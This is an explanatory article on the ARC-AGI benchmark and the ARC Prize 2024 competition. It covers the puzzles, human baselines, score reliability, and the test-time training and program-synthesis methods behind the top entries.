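# ARC Prize 2024: the winning systems, test-time training and what ARC-AGI measures

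## What is ARC-AGI, and who won the 2024 prize?

ARC-AGI is a collection of small visual puzzles that tests whether a machine can work out a new rule from a few examples. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, the usual term for an AI system as versatile as a person. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 under the name ARC. That set is now called ARC-AGI-1, since harder successors came out in 2025 and 2026. In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize 2024, a competition with more than $1 million in prize money on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% at launch to 55.5% when entries closed in November. The team that scored 55.5% won no money, and its score was well short of the 85% required for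 the grand prize.

### The puzzles

Each puzzle, or task, has a few demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid. The grids are rectangles of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, then produce the output grid for each test input. The median task has three demonstration pairs, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the solver gets two attempts at each test input.

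Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones. In the first demonstration pair, the input is a black 3×3 grid with one blue cell in the top left corner, and in the output the whole left column is blue. Several rules fit this pair, such as painting the left column blue, drawing a line down from the coloured cell, or filling the coloured cell's column. In the second pair, the input has one red cell in the centre, and in the output the whole middle column is red. This rules out painting the left column blue, and it rules out the downward line because the cell above the centre has also turned red. The test input is a black grid of four rows and five columns, with a yellow cell in the second column and a green one in the fifth. Filling each coloured cell's column makes the second column yellow and the fifth green, and leaves the rest black. Neither demonstration had two coloured cells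 or a grid of that shape, so the solver needs a rule general enough to apply to both changes.

Real tasks work the same way but have more complex rules. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) gives an easy example in which each red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, each blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cells of two other colours stay as they are. The solver must also get the dimensions of the output grid right, and one wrong cell makes the attempt fail.

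### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Skill depends on prior knowledge and practice as well as on intelligence, and a developer with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. A chess program may beat every human after millions of games and still be useless at draughts. Under Chollet's definition, a test of intelligence should measure how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and experience. He called intelligence "a conversion rate" between information about some situations and the ability to do well across a wide range of future ones, in a passage that ARC Prize (2024), the non-profit behind the competition,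 quoted just after the launch.

Measuring a conversion rate requires control over the inputs, so ARC-AGI limits the experience and prior knowledge a solver can draw on. Each task has its own rule, so practice on other tasks should not give away the answer, and the demonstration pairs are the solver's only experience of the rule. The tasks presuppose only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as that things come as distinct objects, that shapes can enclose or touch one another, and how to count and add small numbers. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, and everyone shares it. No task needs language or facts about the world, so a high score should not depend on a person's schooling or on a program's training on internet text.

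The test's weak point is that its tasks may not be new to the solver. A developer can write thousands of puzzles in the same style and train a model on them, or list likely transformations by hand and have a computer try combinations. Either method can raise a score through practice or built-in knowledge rather than an ability to learn new tasks. To guard against this, the organisers keep the final scoring tasks secret and limit the computing power an entry can use. ARC Prize called beating the test "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI.

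### The evaluation sets and how people do on them

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes the benchmark's four sets of tasks. The public training set has 400 tasks, which are easier and introduce the core concepts. The public evaluation set has another 400, and their solutions are on the internet, where people and language models can access them. The private evaluation set has 100 unpublished tasks, which decided the competitions of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In mid-2024 the organisers added a semi-private evaluation set of 100 tasks for testing commercial models. These are also unpublished, but commercial models run on their owners' servers, so the owners could in principle keep copies of the tasks.

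Chollet and colleagues report that two people attempted the private set, scoring 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every task. The common claim that the puzzles are easy for humans is based on these scores, but two testers are weak evidence for it.

A much larger study gives a less flattering picture. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and typically gave each of them five random tasks from one of the two public sets. About ten people tried each task in the public evaluation set:

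| Attempts allowed | Average share of people who solved a task | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The right-hand column pools about ten people per task, so it shows that ordinary people can solve nearly all of the tasks, but it is weak evidence of how many any one of them would solve. The averages depend on effort. Participants got $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, and a quarter of those on the evaluation set dropped out before finishing. The three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the missing answers are filled in. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate of pay. They also told participants after each attempt whether it was right and scored only the first test input of each task, which made the human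 test slightly more lenient than the machine one.

Humans score around 60% if they are typical crowdworkers and close to 100% if they are careful and have time to spare, so a claim of human-level performance depends on which group is meant. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reports that its system solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set, surpassing the human average of 60.2%. This is correct for crowdworkers given two attempts at the same tasks, but the system's score is far below those of the two testers, who worked on a different set.

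### The 2024 rules and results

Each Kaggle entry had 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task, on a single P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2016. The machine had no internet connection, so entrants could not use commercial models such as GPT-4o, but they could use models with freely downloadable weights, such as Llama 3. The previous contest had allowed only five hours on a weaker processor.

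ARC Prize said it cut off internet access to make cheating and leaks harder. It capped computing because Chollet's definition of intelligence includes efficiency. If efficiency did not count, a large enough brute-force search could solve the puzzles without anything we would call intelligence.

The organisers offered $600,000 for a score of 85%. They first described that threshold as average human performance on the public evaluation set, but corrected this within a day or so because the published human results came only from the easier training tasks. The best-known figure, 83.8%, came from 40 of those tasks. The organisers kept the threshold and called it "somewhat arbitrary".

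To collect any prize, a team had to put its code and methods in the public domain. Entries closed on 10 November 2024 and teams then had two weeks to publish, as ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) explained. In December ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners from a field of 1,430 teams:

| Place | Team | Score on the private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
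| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |
| Not ranked | MindsAI | 55.5% | None |

Li and colleagues won the year's largest award, $50,000, for a paper on combining models that write programs with models that predict the output grid directly.

MindsAI, a team of Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel, had the highest score but was ineligible for the prize because it chose not to publish its code. First place went to the ARChitects. Both teams' systems retrained a language model on each task's demonstration pairs before answering. The organisers require open code to counterbalance the secrecy of the large AI companies, but they later conceded that the rule suits well-funded start-ups badly, and gave MindsAI as the example. Cole and Osman described their method in 2025 and reported that their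 final system scored 58% on the private set, somewhat above the official figure. The team then entered the 2025 competition with open code and came third.

Alongside the Kaggle contest, the organisers ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, with no prizes. Entrants could use the internet and any commercial model, and could spend up to $10,000 on a run, roughly 1,000 times the computing budget on Kaggle. The main score came from the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists Jeremy Berman's entry as the year's best, with 53.6%, ahead of a joint team from MIT and Cornell with 47.5%. Commercial models with minimal prompting did far worse, with OpenAI's o1-preview getting 18%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GPT-4o 5%. ARC Prize was surprised that the larger budget had produced no lead over Kaggle, but later in December OpenAI's o3 beat every score on both leaderboards.

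### How far the scores can be trusted

The private set has only 100 tasks, so scores on it are imprecise. If we treat those tasks as a random draw from all the tasks Chollet might have written, the score of a system with a true success rate of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, which is about five percentage points for scores near 50%. The ARChitects' 53.5% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 63%.

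MindsAI's two-point lead is weak evidence of a better method. Both systems faced the same 100 tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks affected them equally, and the comparison depends only on the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. If there were only two such tasks and MindsAI solved both, chance alone would produce that result one time in four. If there were twenty and MindsAI solved eleven, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 41% of the time. No possible split makes a two-point lead strong evidence. The ARChitects' lead of 13.5 points over second place is stronger evidence, at nearly two standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption that the two results are independent. The rise from 33% to 53.5% is about three standard errors.

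Overfitting is a problem as well as sampling error, because entrants had been getting scores on the same tasks for years. The private set had not changed since 2019, and by the end of 2024 entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on it over four competitions. (Kaggle took 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, so the estimate presumably leaves out many that failed to run.) A team that changes a setting, resubmits and keeps the change if its score goes up is learning about those 100 tasks without seeing them, and some of the gain will not carry over to new tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges this risk. The size of the effect is unknown, but I doubt it explains a twenty-point rise.

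For the 2025 competition, the organisers switched to a new, harder set of tasks, ARC-AGI-2. They also began using separate tasks for the scores teams saw during the contest (120 semi-private tasks) and for the final ranking (120 private tasks).

Some of the private tasks were also poor tests of what Chollet wanted to measure. In the 2020 competition, every team used some form of brute-force program search. Together they solved 49% of the private tasks, though no single entry came close to that. Because brute-force search could solve about half of the tasks, ARC Prize concluded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 is of little use for measuring general intelligence.

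Comparisons between scores on different task sets are the least reliable. When the organisers set up the second leaderboard, they ran older systems and commercial models on both the public and the semi-private tasks, and published the results in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Johan Sokrates Wind's winning program from 2020 solved 39% of the public tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%. A system that had GPT-4o write and revise Python programs scored about the same on both, with 42% and 43%.

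ARC Prize listed several possible causes, including small samples, models trained on the public solutions, and a real difference in difficulty. Wind's result narrows these down a little. The 22-point drop is nearly five standard errors, too large to be chance, and a hand-written search program is not trained on solutions from the internet. The remaining explanations are that the task sets differ in difficulty or that the program's author fitted it too closely to the public tasks.

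The choice of task set can reverse a ranking. The MIT and Cornell team beat Berman on the public tasks, 62.8% to 58.5%, but lost to him on the semi-private ones. The ARChitects' 53.5% and Berman's 53.6% aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and from budgets that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

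## How did test-time training produce the two highest scores?

MindsAI reached 55.5% and the ARChitects 53.5% with test-time training, which means retraining the model on each task's demonstration pairs. When the ARChitects later tested the parts of their system one at a time, adding test-time training raised its score on the public evaluation set from 18.3% to 44.5%.

### Why a frozen model does badly

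A language model normally answers every question with the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Given an ARC-AGI task, it reads the demonstration pairs and the test input as one string and predicts the output grid one cell at a time. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, but they often fail when the pattern is unlike anything in their training data. The model that scored 18.3% had already trained on a huge number of ARC-style grids, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause its failures.

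Cole and Osman suggest two reasons for the failures. The first is that a model can misread the task early and has no way to start again. They describe a task in which the answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no other. A model that begins by looking for the thinnest line will process every grid in terms of thickness and lose the information about crossings. The second is that a model can find the right rule but get a cell or two wrong when applying it. They did not test either explanation directly.

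Test-time training turns the demonstration pairs into practice puzzles. Suppose a task has three pairs. The system hides the third output and has the model predict it from the first two pairs and the third input. Since the true output is available, the system can measure the error and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. It then does the same with the other outputs, and with rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the whole task. There are eight orientations and about 3.6 million ways to permute ten colours, so even three pairs produce more practice puzzles than the system has time to use.

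In symbols, if $(x_j, y_j)$ are the demonstration pairs, $t$ is an augmentation and $\theta$ stands for the weights, training reduces

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_j \log P_\theta\big(t(y_j) \mid t(x_j),\ \text{the other pairs under } t\big).$$

The system takes only a few training steps to lower $L$, answers the test input, and restores the original weights before the next task. The training doesn't use the hidden test output. If the thinnest-line rule gives the wrong colour for some demonstration pair, the error moves the weights away from that rule. Training can't help if the rule fits every pair, because there is no error to correct.

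Yu Sun and colleagues proposed the general idea of test-time training in 2020 for image classifiers given pictures unlike their training data. Cole and Osman later applied it to ARC, and an early version of their system won the 2023 ARCathon, a predecessor of ARC Prize.

### The ARChitects' system

The ARChitects started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model with freely downloadable weights. Franzen and colleagues cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to 64. An ordinary vocabulary has single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers, so neighbouring cells written as digits can be merged into one token. With the smaller vocabulary, each cell is exactly one token. The 64 tokens are ten digits for the colours, a line break, five markers and 48 letters. The system puts the letters at the start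 of each task. They carry no information about the puzzle but slightly improved the results, and the team guesses that they give the model extra room for computation.

The model then trained for 98 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, using only RE-ARC. Michael Hodel of MindsAI wrote RE-ARC as a set of programs that each generate new examples of one of the 400 public training tasks. It supplies unlimited examples of those 400 rules but no new rules. Other collections, such as ConceptARC and ARC-Heavy, contain new puzzles in the same style, some of which may share a rule with an evaluation task. The team used only RE-ARC to avoid this "conceptual leakage".

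For each evaluation task, the system starts from this trained model and runs 64 small training steps, which take about 51 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The system presents the demonstration pairs in varying orders, orientations and colours, and the model must predict every output except the first, which is impossible to predict without an example of the rule. To save memory, the system keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

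The next step is to generate candidate answers. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as grids get larger. If a model assigns a 99% probability to each correct cell of a 10×10 grid, the whole correct grid has a probability of about 37%, and at 97% per cell this drops to less than 5%. Always taking the most likely token produces only one answer, and random sampling can miss good answers or repeat the same one.

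The ARChitects used a depth-first search instead. It extends a partial grid with every token that keeps the running probability above a threshold, and backs up when no such token remains. The running probability can only fall, so the search can abandon a grid that drops below the threshold without missing any answer above it. With the team's threshold of 9%, each view (an augmented version of the task) can have at most 11 answers, because 12 would have a total probability of more than 100%. The system searches 16 views, which together yielded an average of only 9.3 different candidates per task.

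A lower threshold finds more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Lowering it from 9% to 0.5% raised the share of public tasks with the correct answer among the candidates from 76% to 83.5%. But it left about 85 candidates per task, and the final score rose by only 0.2 points. The run took 135 hours instead of 21.

To choose its two attempts, the system returns to the same model and asks how probable each candidate is under 16 further views. It multiplies these probabilities and submits the two candidates with the highest products. This is a product of experts, with the views of the task as the experts. Here is an invented case with three views:

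| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.0060 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.283 | 0.0225 |

Averaging picks A, while multiplying favors B by a factor of almost four because A has a low probability under the second view. Multiplying helps because the model writes a grid from the top left and sometimes has to fill in a cell before it has worked out the rest. A mistake that is probable in one orientation may be improbable in another, whereas the correct answer is correct in all of them. However, a single bad view can also cause the correct answer to lose.

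Franzen and colleagues prove that the normalised product is, on average, at least as close to the true distribution as a randomly chosen view. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for $m$ views the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar P) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P_j) + \log Z, \qquad \log Z \le 0,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution over answers, $\hat P_j$ is the model's distribution under view $j$, $\bar P$ is their normalised geometric mean and $Z$ is the normalising constant. The more the views disagree, the more negative $\log Z$ becomes. But the theorem is no reason to prefer multiplying to averaging, since a plain average also does at least as well as a random view by this measure. The case for multiplying is experimental. It scored 71.6% on the public set against 66.6% for averaging, and it came first with all eight methods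 of generating candidates that the team tried.

### What each part added

The team measured the contribution of each part by adding them in order, on the 400 public evaluation tasks. They also ran a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B:

| System | NeMo-Minitron-8B | Gain in points | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 18.3% | – | 14.9% |
| Plus test-time training | 44.5% | 26.2 | 40.9% |
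| Plus one answer from each of 16 views | 62.5% | 18.0 | 52.9% |
| Plus product of experts | 67.6% | 5.1 | 59.5% |
| Plus depth-first search | 71.6% | 4.0 | 61.4% |

Test-time training accounted for about half of the total gain, and it helped the small model almost exactly as much as the large one. Most of the rest came from using 16 views of each task, which added 18 points. These gains depend on the order in which the team added the components, so the views might have added more or less if they had come first.

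The 71.6% is not comparable with the 53.5% from the contest. It comes from the public tasks, which Cole and Osman describe as easier than the private ones, and the two runs used different hardware and separately trained versions of the model. The team also compared thresholds and ranking rules on the same 400 tasks, so the best settings may suit those tasks a little too well. The original language model may have seen some of the public solutions on the internet, though it probably couldn't recall many, since its starting score was 18.3%. Reassuringly, the system scored 73.3% on ConceptARC with the same settings.

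The run over all 400 tasks took 20 hours and 50 minutes on one RTX 4090. At the team's assumed price of 36 cents an hour, that is $7.50, or just under 2 cents a task. This is the cost of solving one more task with an existing system, and it excludes the 98 H100 hours of initial training. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the initial training comes to $294, or another 73 cents a task when spread over the same 400 tasks.

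### MindsAI's method

MindsAI used the same basic method with a different kind of model, LongT5, which has an encoder that reads the whole puzzle before a separate decoder writes the answer. Each cell in the encoder can draw on information from every other cell, whereas each token in a decoder-only model like NeMo-Minitron can draw only on the tokens before it. Cole and Osman report that LongT5 did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size, but they couldn't establish whether the encoder's two-way attention was the cause. MindsAI also updated all of the model's weights at test time, while the ARChitects trained a small added set.

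To choose an answer, MindsAI's system solves several rotated and reflected versions of the task, turns each answer back to the original orientation and takes a vote. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with a modest share of the votes. The results on the 100 private tasks, with two hours on a single P100, were:

| LongT5 model | Frozen | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
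|---|---|---|---|
| Base, full training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Cole and Osman report gains of 260% and 300% for the base model, but its score rose from 5 to 13 and then to 39, so the gains were 160% and 200%. They didn't report a score for test-time training without voting. Their later score of 58% came from a version with further optimisation and more training on ARC-style puzzles.

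That training used far more varied data than the ARChitects' training on RE-ARC. It included RE-ARC, ConceptARC, augmented copies of the official public tasks and several kinds of synthetic puzzle, such as repairing a symmetrical pattern or running a cellular automaton, where simple rules update each cell based on its neighbours. The team also added general text, mathematics and computer code, and found that code helped more than ordinary language tasks.

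With so much practice, the model might have learned many of the rules in advance. Cole and Osman argue that practice mainly taught it how such puzzles work, including that simple rules are likelier and that a rule must fit every pair. Their table partly supports this. The large model beat the base model when both were frozen, but the base model, which had about ten times the training data, did much better than the large one after test-time training. Practice seems to have made it better at learning from a new task. But the models also differ in size, and a model might relearn a half-remembered rule faster than it learns a new one, so this doesn't rule out leakage.

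A system with no earlier training provides a cleaner test. Chollet and colleagues describe one, CompressARC by Liao and Gu, which has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its design has some of the puzzles' symmetries built in, but it cannot have memorised any rules from other puzzles. Training on the task alone can therefore solve some of these puzzles, though systems that first trained on other puzzles solve far more.

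### Which details matter

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, varied the method one piece at a time. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 80 public evaluation tasks, with equal numbers from four levels of difficulty. Test-time training raised the score about sixfold, from 5 to 29. (The paper prints these as percentages, but its other figures add up only if 29 is a number of tasks, which would be 36% of the 80.)

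Leaving out the augmentations during test-time training hurt the most, reducing the number of tasks solved from 29 to 13. This makes sense, because without them a task with three example pairs gives only six practice puzzles, made by hiding one pair and reordering the other two. Training on single input–output pairs, without the other pairs as context, reduced the number solved to 18, and training one set of added weights for all the tasks together reduced it to 22. Akyürek and colleagues think the shared weights did worse because every ARC task has the same format, so the model has trouble telling tasks apart and the updates for one interfere with those for another. They had tuned the method's settings on the same 80 tasks, which may make the full version look somewhat better than it is.

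With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and all 400 public tasks, their score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. (The match with the ARChitects' starting score is a coincidence.) The higher score came from voting over several views as well as test-time training, so the gain overstates the effect of the weight updates. The ARChitects' 26-point gain is better evidence of that effect because test-time training was the only change at that step.

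The details of test-time training also affect the score. Li and colleagues, who won the 2024 paper award, had a grid-predicting model that scored 39.3% with a simpler version of test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues raised the same model's score to 53.0% with their own procedure, which used a separate set of added weights for each task, more augmentations and a two-stage vote.

They also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks, with ten examples of each. The average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The method helped most with tasks that have a regular structure, such as closing brackets in the right order, but the score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The method therefore also helps outside coloured-grid puzzles, but the benefit was much smaller on tasks that the frozen model could already do fairly well.

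### The harder tasks of 2025

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that the 2024 systems scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025. Whatever ability those systems had gained to learn new rules, little of it carried over to more complex rules.

McGovern's experiments hint that weight updates give a network tools it lacks, rather than only helping it choose among those it has. His network had only 7 million parameters and stored a short learned code for each task. If it already had the tools it needed, learning a new code to select them should have been enough. But training only the codes gave a score near zero on new tasks, and updating the whole network worked best. His entry scored 6.67% on the semi-private tasks. The finding about weight updates may not hold for the ARChitects' system, because a model a thousand times larger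 might already have more of the tools.

The 2025 contest allowed 12 hours on four L4 processors, which provided much more computing power than the single P100 of 2024. A team called NVARC got the top score on the private tasks, 24.03%, again with test-time training. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, a kind of data the ARChitects had avoided for fear of leakage. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, after replacing their cell-by-cell model with one that repeatedly revises the whole grid. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using a more elaborate version of its test-time training and voting.

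NVARC's winning run cost about 20 cents a task. Its score was less than half the best systems' scores on the original tasks a year earlier, even though at least two untrained people had solved each new task.

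## How did the systems that search for programs work?

MindsAI and the ARChitects trained models to write the output grid directly, which ARC researchers call transduction. The main alternative is induction, or program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. Induction systems dominated the 2020 competition, and one topped the 2024 public leaderboard before o3.

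### Brute-force search

The early systems used a small language made for ARC puzzles, with operations such as reflecting a grid, cropping it to its largest object or filling an enclosed area. The solver tried chains of operations until one produced the correct output for every demonstration pair. With 100 operations there are 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four, so the solver could only find short programs. It also failed if the language lacked an operation that the task needed.

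The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks this way, and alijs reached 40% in 2024. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49 of the 100 tasks. For each of those 49, somebody had written the necessary operations without seeing the task, and a computer only had to find the right combination. In that sense, about half of the private set needed no new idea. Choosing the operations was still hard, since the best single list covered only 20 tasks. With so many entries, a few of the 49 may also have been solved by luck.

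A system that solved exactly those 49 tasks would score 49%. The ARChitects scored 53.5%, so they solved at least about five tasks that the 2020 searches did not. The real number is probably higher, because they are unlikely to have solved all 49, but it can't be worked out from the total score.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can shrink the search by proposing only plausible programs. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) described a system that had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per task. The prompt showed the grids as both images and text, because GPT-4o couldn't read cell colours from images of grids larger than 12×12. The system ran every program on the demonstration inputs and picked the 12 failed programs whose outputs were closest to correct. It showed GPT-4o their actual outputs next to the correct ones, and GPT-4o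 wrote about 3,000 attempted repairs. The system then submitted the test outputs that came up most often among programs that reproduced every demonstration pair.

The invented column-filling task shows how one cycle works. The coloured cell is in the top left corner in the first pair and in the centre in the second. Suppose the model writes one program that draws a line down from the coloured cell and another that paints the left column in that cell's colour. Both reproduce the first pair. On the second pair, the line-drawing program gets eight of the nine cells right and the other program gets four, so the system picks the line-drawing program for repair. It misses only the cell above the centre, and the obvious fix is to start painting from the top row. The repaired program reproduces both pairs, and the system runs it on the test input.

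A program that passes can still be wrong. Each demonstration has only one coloured cell, so a program that stops after the first coloured cell it finds would also pass, but it would leave one of the two columns in the test grid unpainted.

Repair raised Greenblatt's score on 100 public evaluation tasks from 37% to 50% with three guesses per task (48% with the usual two). Without repair, his score rose by about three points each time the number of programs doubled. At that rate, 3,000 more fresh programs would have added only two points.

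Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a record, but the previous best of 34% came from the private tasks. Commenters pointed out that the same older system had scored 52% on the public ones, and he agreed that he wouldn't have claimed a record had he known. A version with 2,048 programs per task later scored 43% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's analysis of OpenAI's o1 model. It scored 42% on the public tasks, so memorised public solutions probably don't explain the result.

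### Repairing programs over several generations

Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, repeated the repair step over several generations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the programmer. His system ranks programs by how many demonstration outputs they reproduce exactly, then by how many cells they get right in the others. The best become parents, and the model writes revised versions of them. If no program in the first generation reproduces all the pairs, the search continues on two tracks:

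| Generation | One parent per prompt | Several parents per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 new programs, shared by both tracks | – |
| 2 | 10 parents, 10 revisions each | 5 prompts, 5 programs each |
| 3 | 5 parents, 5 revisions each | 5 prompts, 5 programs each |
| 4 | 5 parents, 5 revisions each | – |

The second track exists because ranking can discard useful programs. If thirty programs solve only the first two pairs and one program solves only the third, the ten best will all fail on the third pair. The prompts with several parents therefore include the best programs for each pair, so that the model can merge them.

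Berman tested whether using several generations helps, on 60 training tasks with 200 programs per task. Four generations of 50 programs solved 45 tasks and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greenblatt's 13-point gain is better evidence that repair works.

Berman scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with at most 500 programs per task, compared with Greenblatt's 43%. Part of the improvement came from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, since Sonnet also did better when prompted directly.

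Reaching the grand prize just by sampling more programs would have been very expensive. The organisers estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per task to score 85%. Greenblatt estimated that 70% would take about two million, assuming that repair keeps fixing a fifth of the failures. On the same assumptions, 85% would take another 6.25 doublings, or roughly 160 million programs. Both estimates extend a straight-line trend far beyond the data.

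### Is this brute force?

Greenblatt thought his result counted against Chollet's view that language models learn nothing new once their weights are fixed. He argued that a score of 50% requires at least a little learning on each task, and that picking the best of a few thousand programs is not learning. He concluded that the model must do some learning when it reads the demonstration pairs. Commenters quoted Chollet as saying that such systems are program synthesis, with the model supplying intuition about where to search.

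Several readers on the blog of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, called his method a fancier kind of brute force. He replied that generating random Python programs would never work, and that an updated version of his method still scored 36% on public tasks with about 256 programs per task.

A rough count supports him. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$, but specifying even a short Python program character by character takes hundreds of bits. The model must supply the rest. The dispute with Chollet, however, is about what GPT-4o got from the demonstration pairs, and the count doesn't separate that from what it already knew about Python and grid puzzles.

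### The same model trained both ways

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li et al., 2024) compared the two approaches by training the same kind of language model twice on the same puzzles, once to write programs and once to predict output grids. On the public evaluation set, the model that wrote programs scored 38%, the model that predicted grids scored 43%, and the two together scored 56.75%.

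Combining the two models helped because they solved partly different tasks. Judging by the scores, at most about 24% of the tasks were solved by both, so the grid predictor failed on more than a third of those that the program writer solved. Programs did better on tasks that need precise computation or several concepts in sequence, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier, perceptual ones. For example, a program can count the cells in each object and copy a pattern that many times without error, but code that recognises a roughly drawn shape is awkward to write.

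A system that writes programs can check them by running them on the demonstration inputs, where the correct outputs are known. A system that predicts the output grid directly has no such check, because its grid answers only the test input, whose correct output is hidden. It could be tried on a held-back demonstration pair, but success there wouldn't confirm its answer to the test. The ARChitects' product of experts is a substitute for a check, but it measures only the probability the model assigns to an answer from several views of the task, and the model can be wrong in all of them.

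Li and colleagues used this difference to combine the two. Their system submits the program writer's answer if some program reproduces all the demonstration pairs, and the grid predictor's answer otherwise. They put the rate of false positives, programs that pass this check but fail the test, at about 9%. The full method was too slow for Kaggle, and a scaled-down version scored only 19% on the private set.

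The model that predicts grids scored 53.0% on the public tasks with Akyürek and colleagues' version of test-time training, and adding the model that writes programs raised the score to 62.8%. The joint MIT and Cornell entry used this combination, and ARC Prize reported that training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles had improved its performance.

Two other 2024 systems combined elements of the approaches. One was Omni-ARC, by Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second on Kaggle. His *Solution Summary* (2024) describes one language model that he trained on several jobs, including predicting outputs and learning what a task's input grids look like. The extra jobs are meant to help the model better understand each puzzle's structure. Omni-ARC also used test-time training.

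Bonnet and Macfarlane (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, replaced code with a list of numbers, $z$, that stands for the task's rule. One network guesses $z$ from the demonstration pairs, and another produces an output grid from $z$ and an input grid. At test time the system adjusts $z$ to make the correct demonstration outputs $y_j$ as probable as possible given their inputs $x_j$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x_j, z).$$

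It then applies $z^*$ to the test input. Unlike test-time training, the search doesn't change the network's weights. It adjusts $z$ in small steps, which wouldn't work in Python, where changing one character usually breaks the program. In a toy experiment with 4×4 grids and two numbers in $z$, Bonnet and Macfarlane found that the patterns changed smoothly as $z$ changed. However, the search can find only rules that the second network can already carry out.

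### Did the top systems combine both methods?

After the 2024 competition, the organisers said that all the top scores came from combining induction and transduction. The teams' own descriptions contradict this:

| System | Score | Evaluation set | Predicts grids | Searches for programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Private | Yes | No |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Private | Yes | No |
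| Berman | 53.6% | Semi-private | No | Yes |
| MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | Semi-private | Yes | Yes |

The row for MindsAI relies on the method that Cole and Osman published in 2025. The evidence for the ARChitects is clearer. Franzen and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions induction only as other people's work, and their contest write-up, *The LLM ARChitect* (2024), describes only direct prediction. Its depth-first search runs over possible output grids, not programs.

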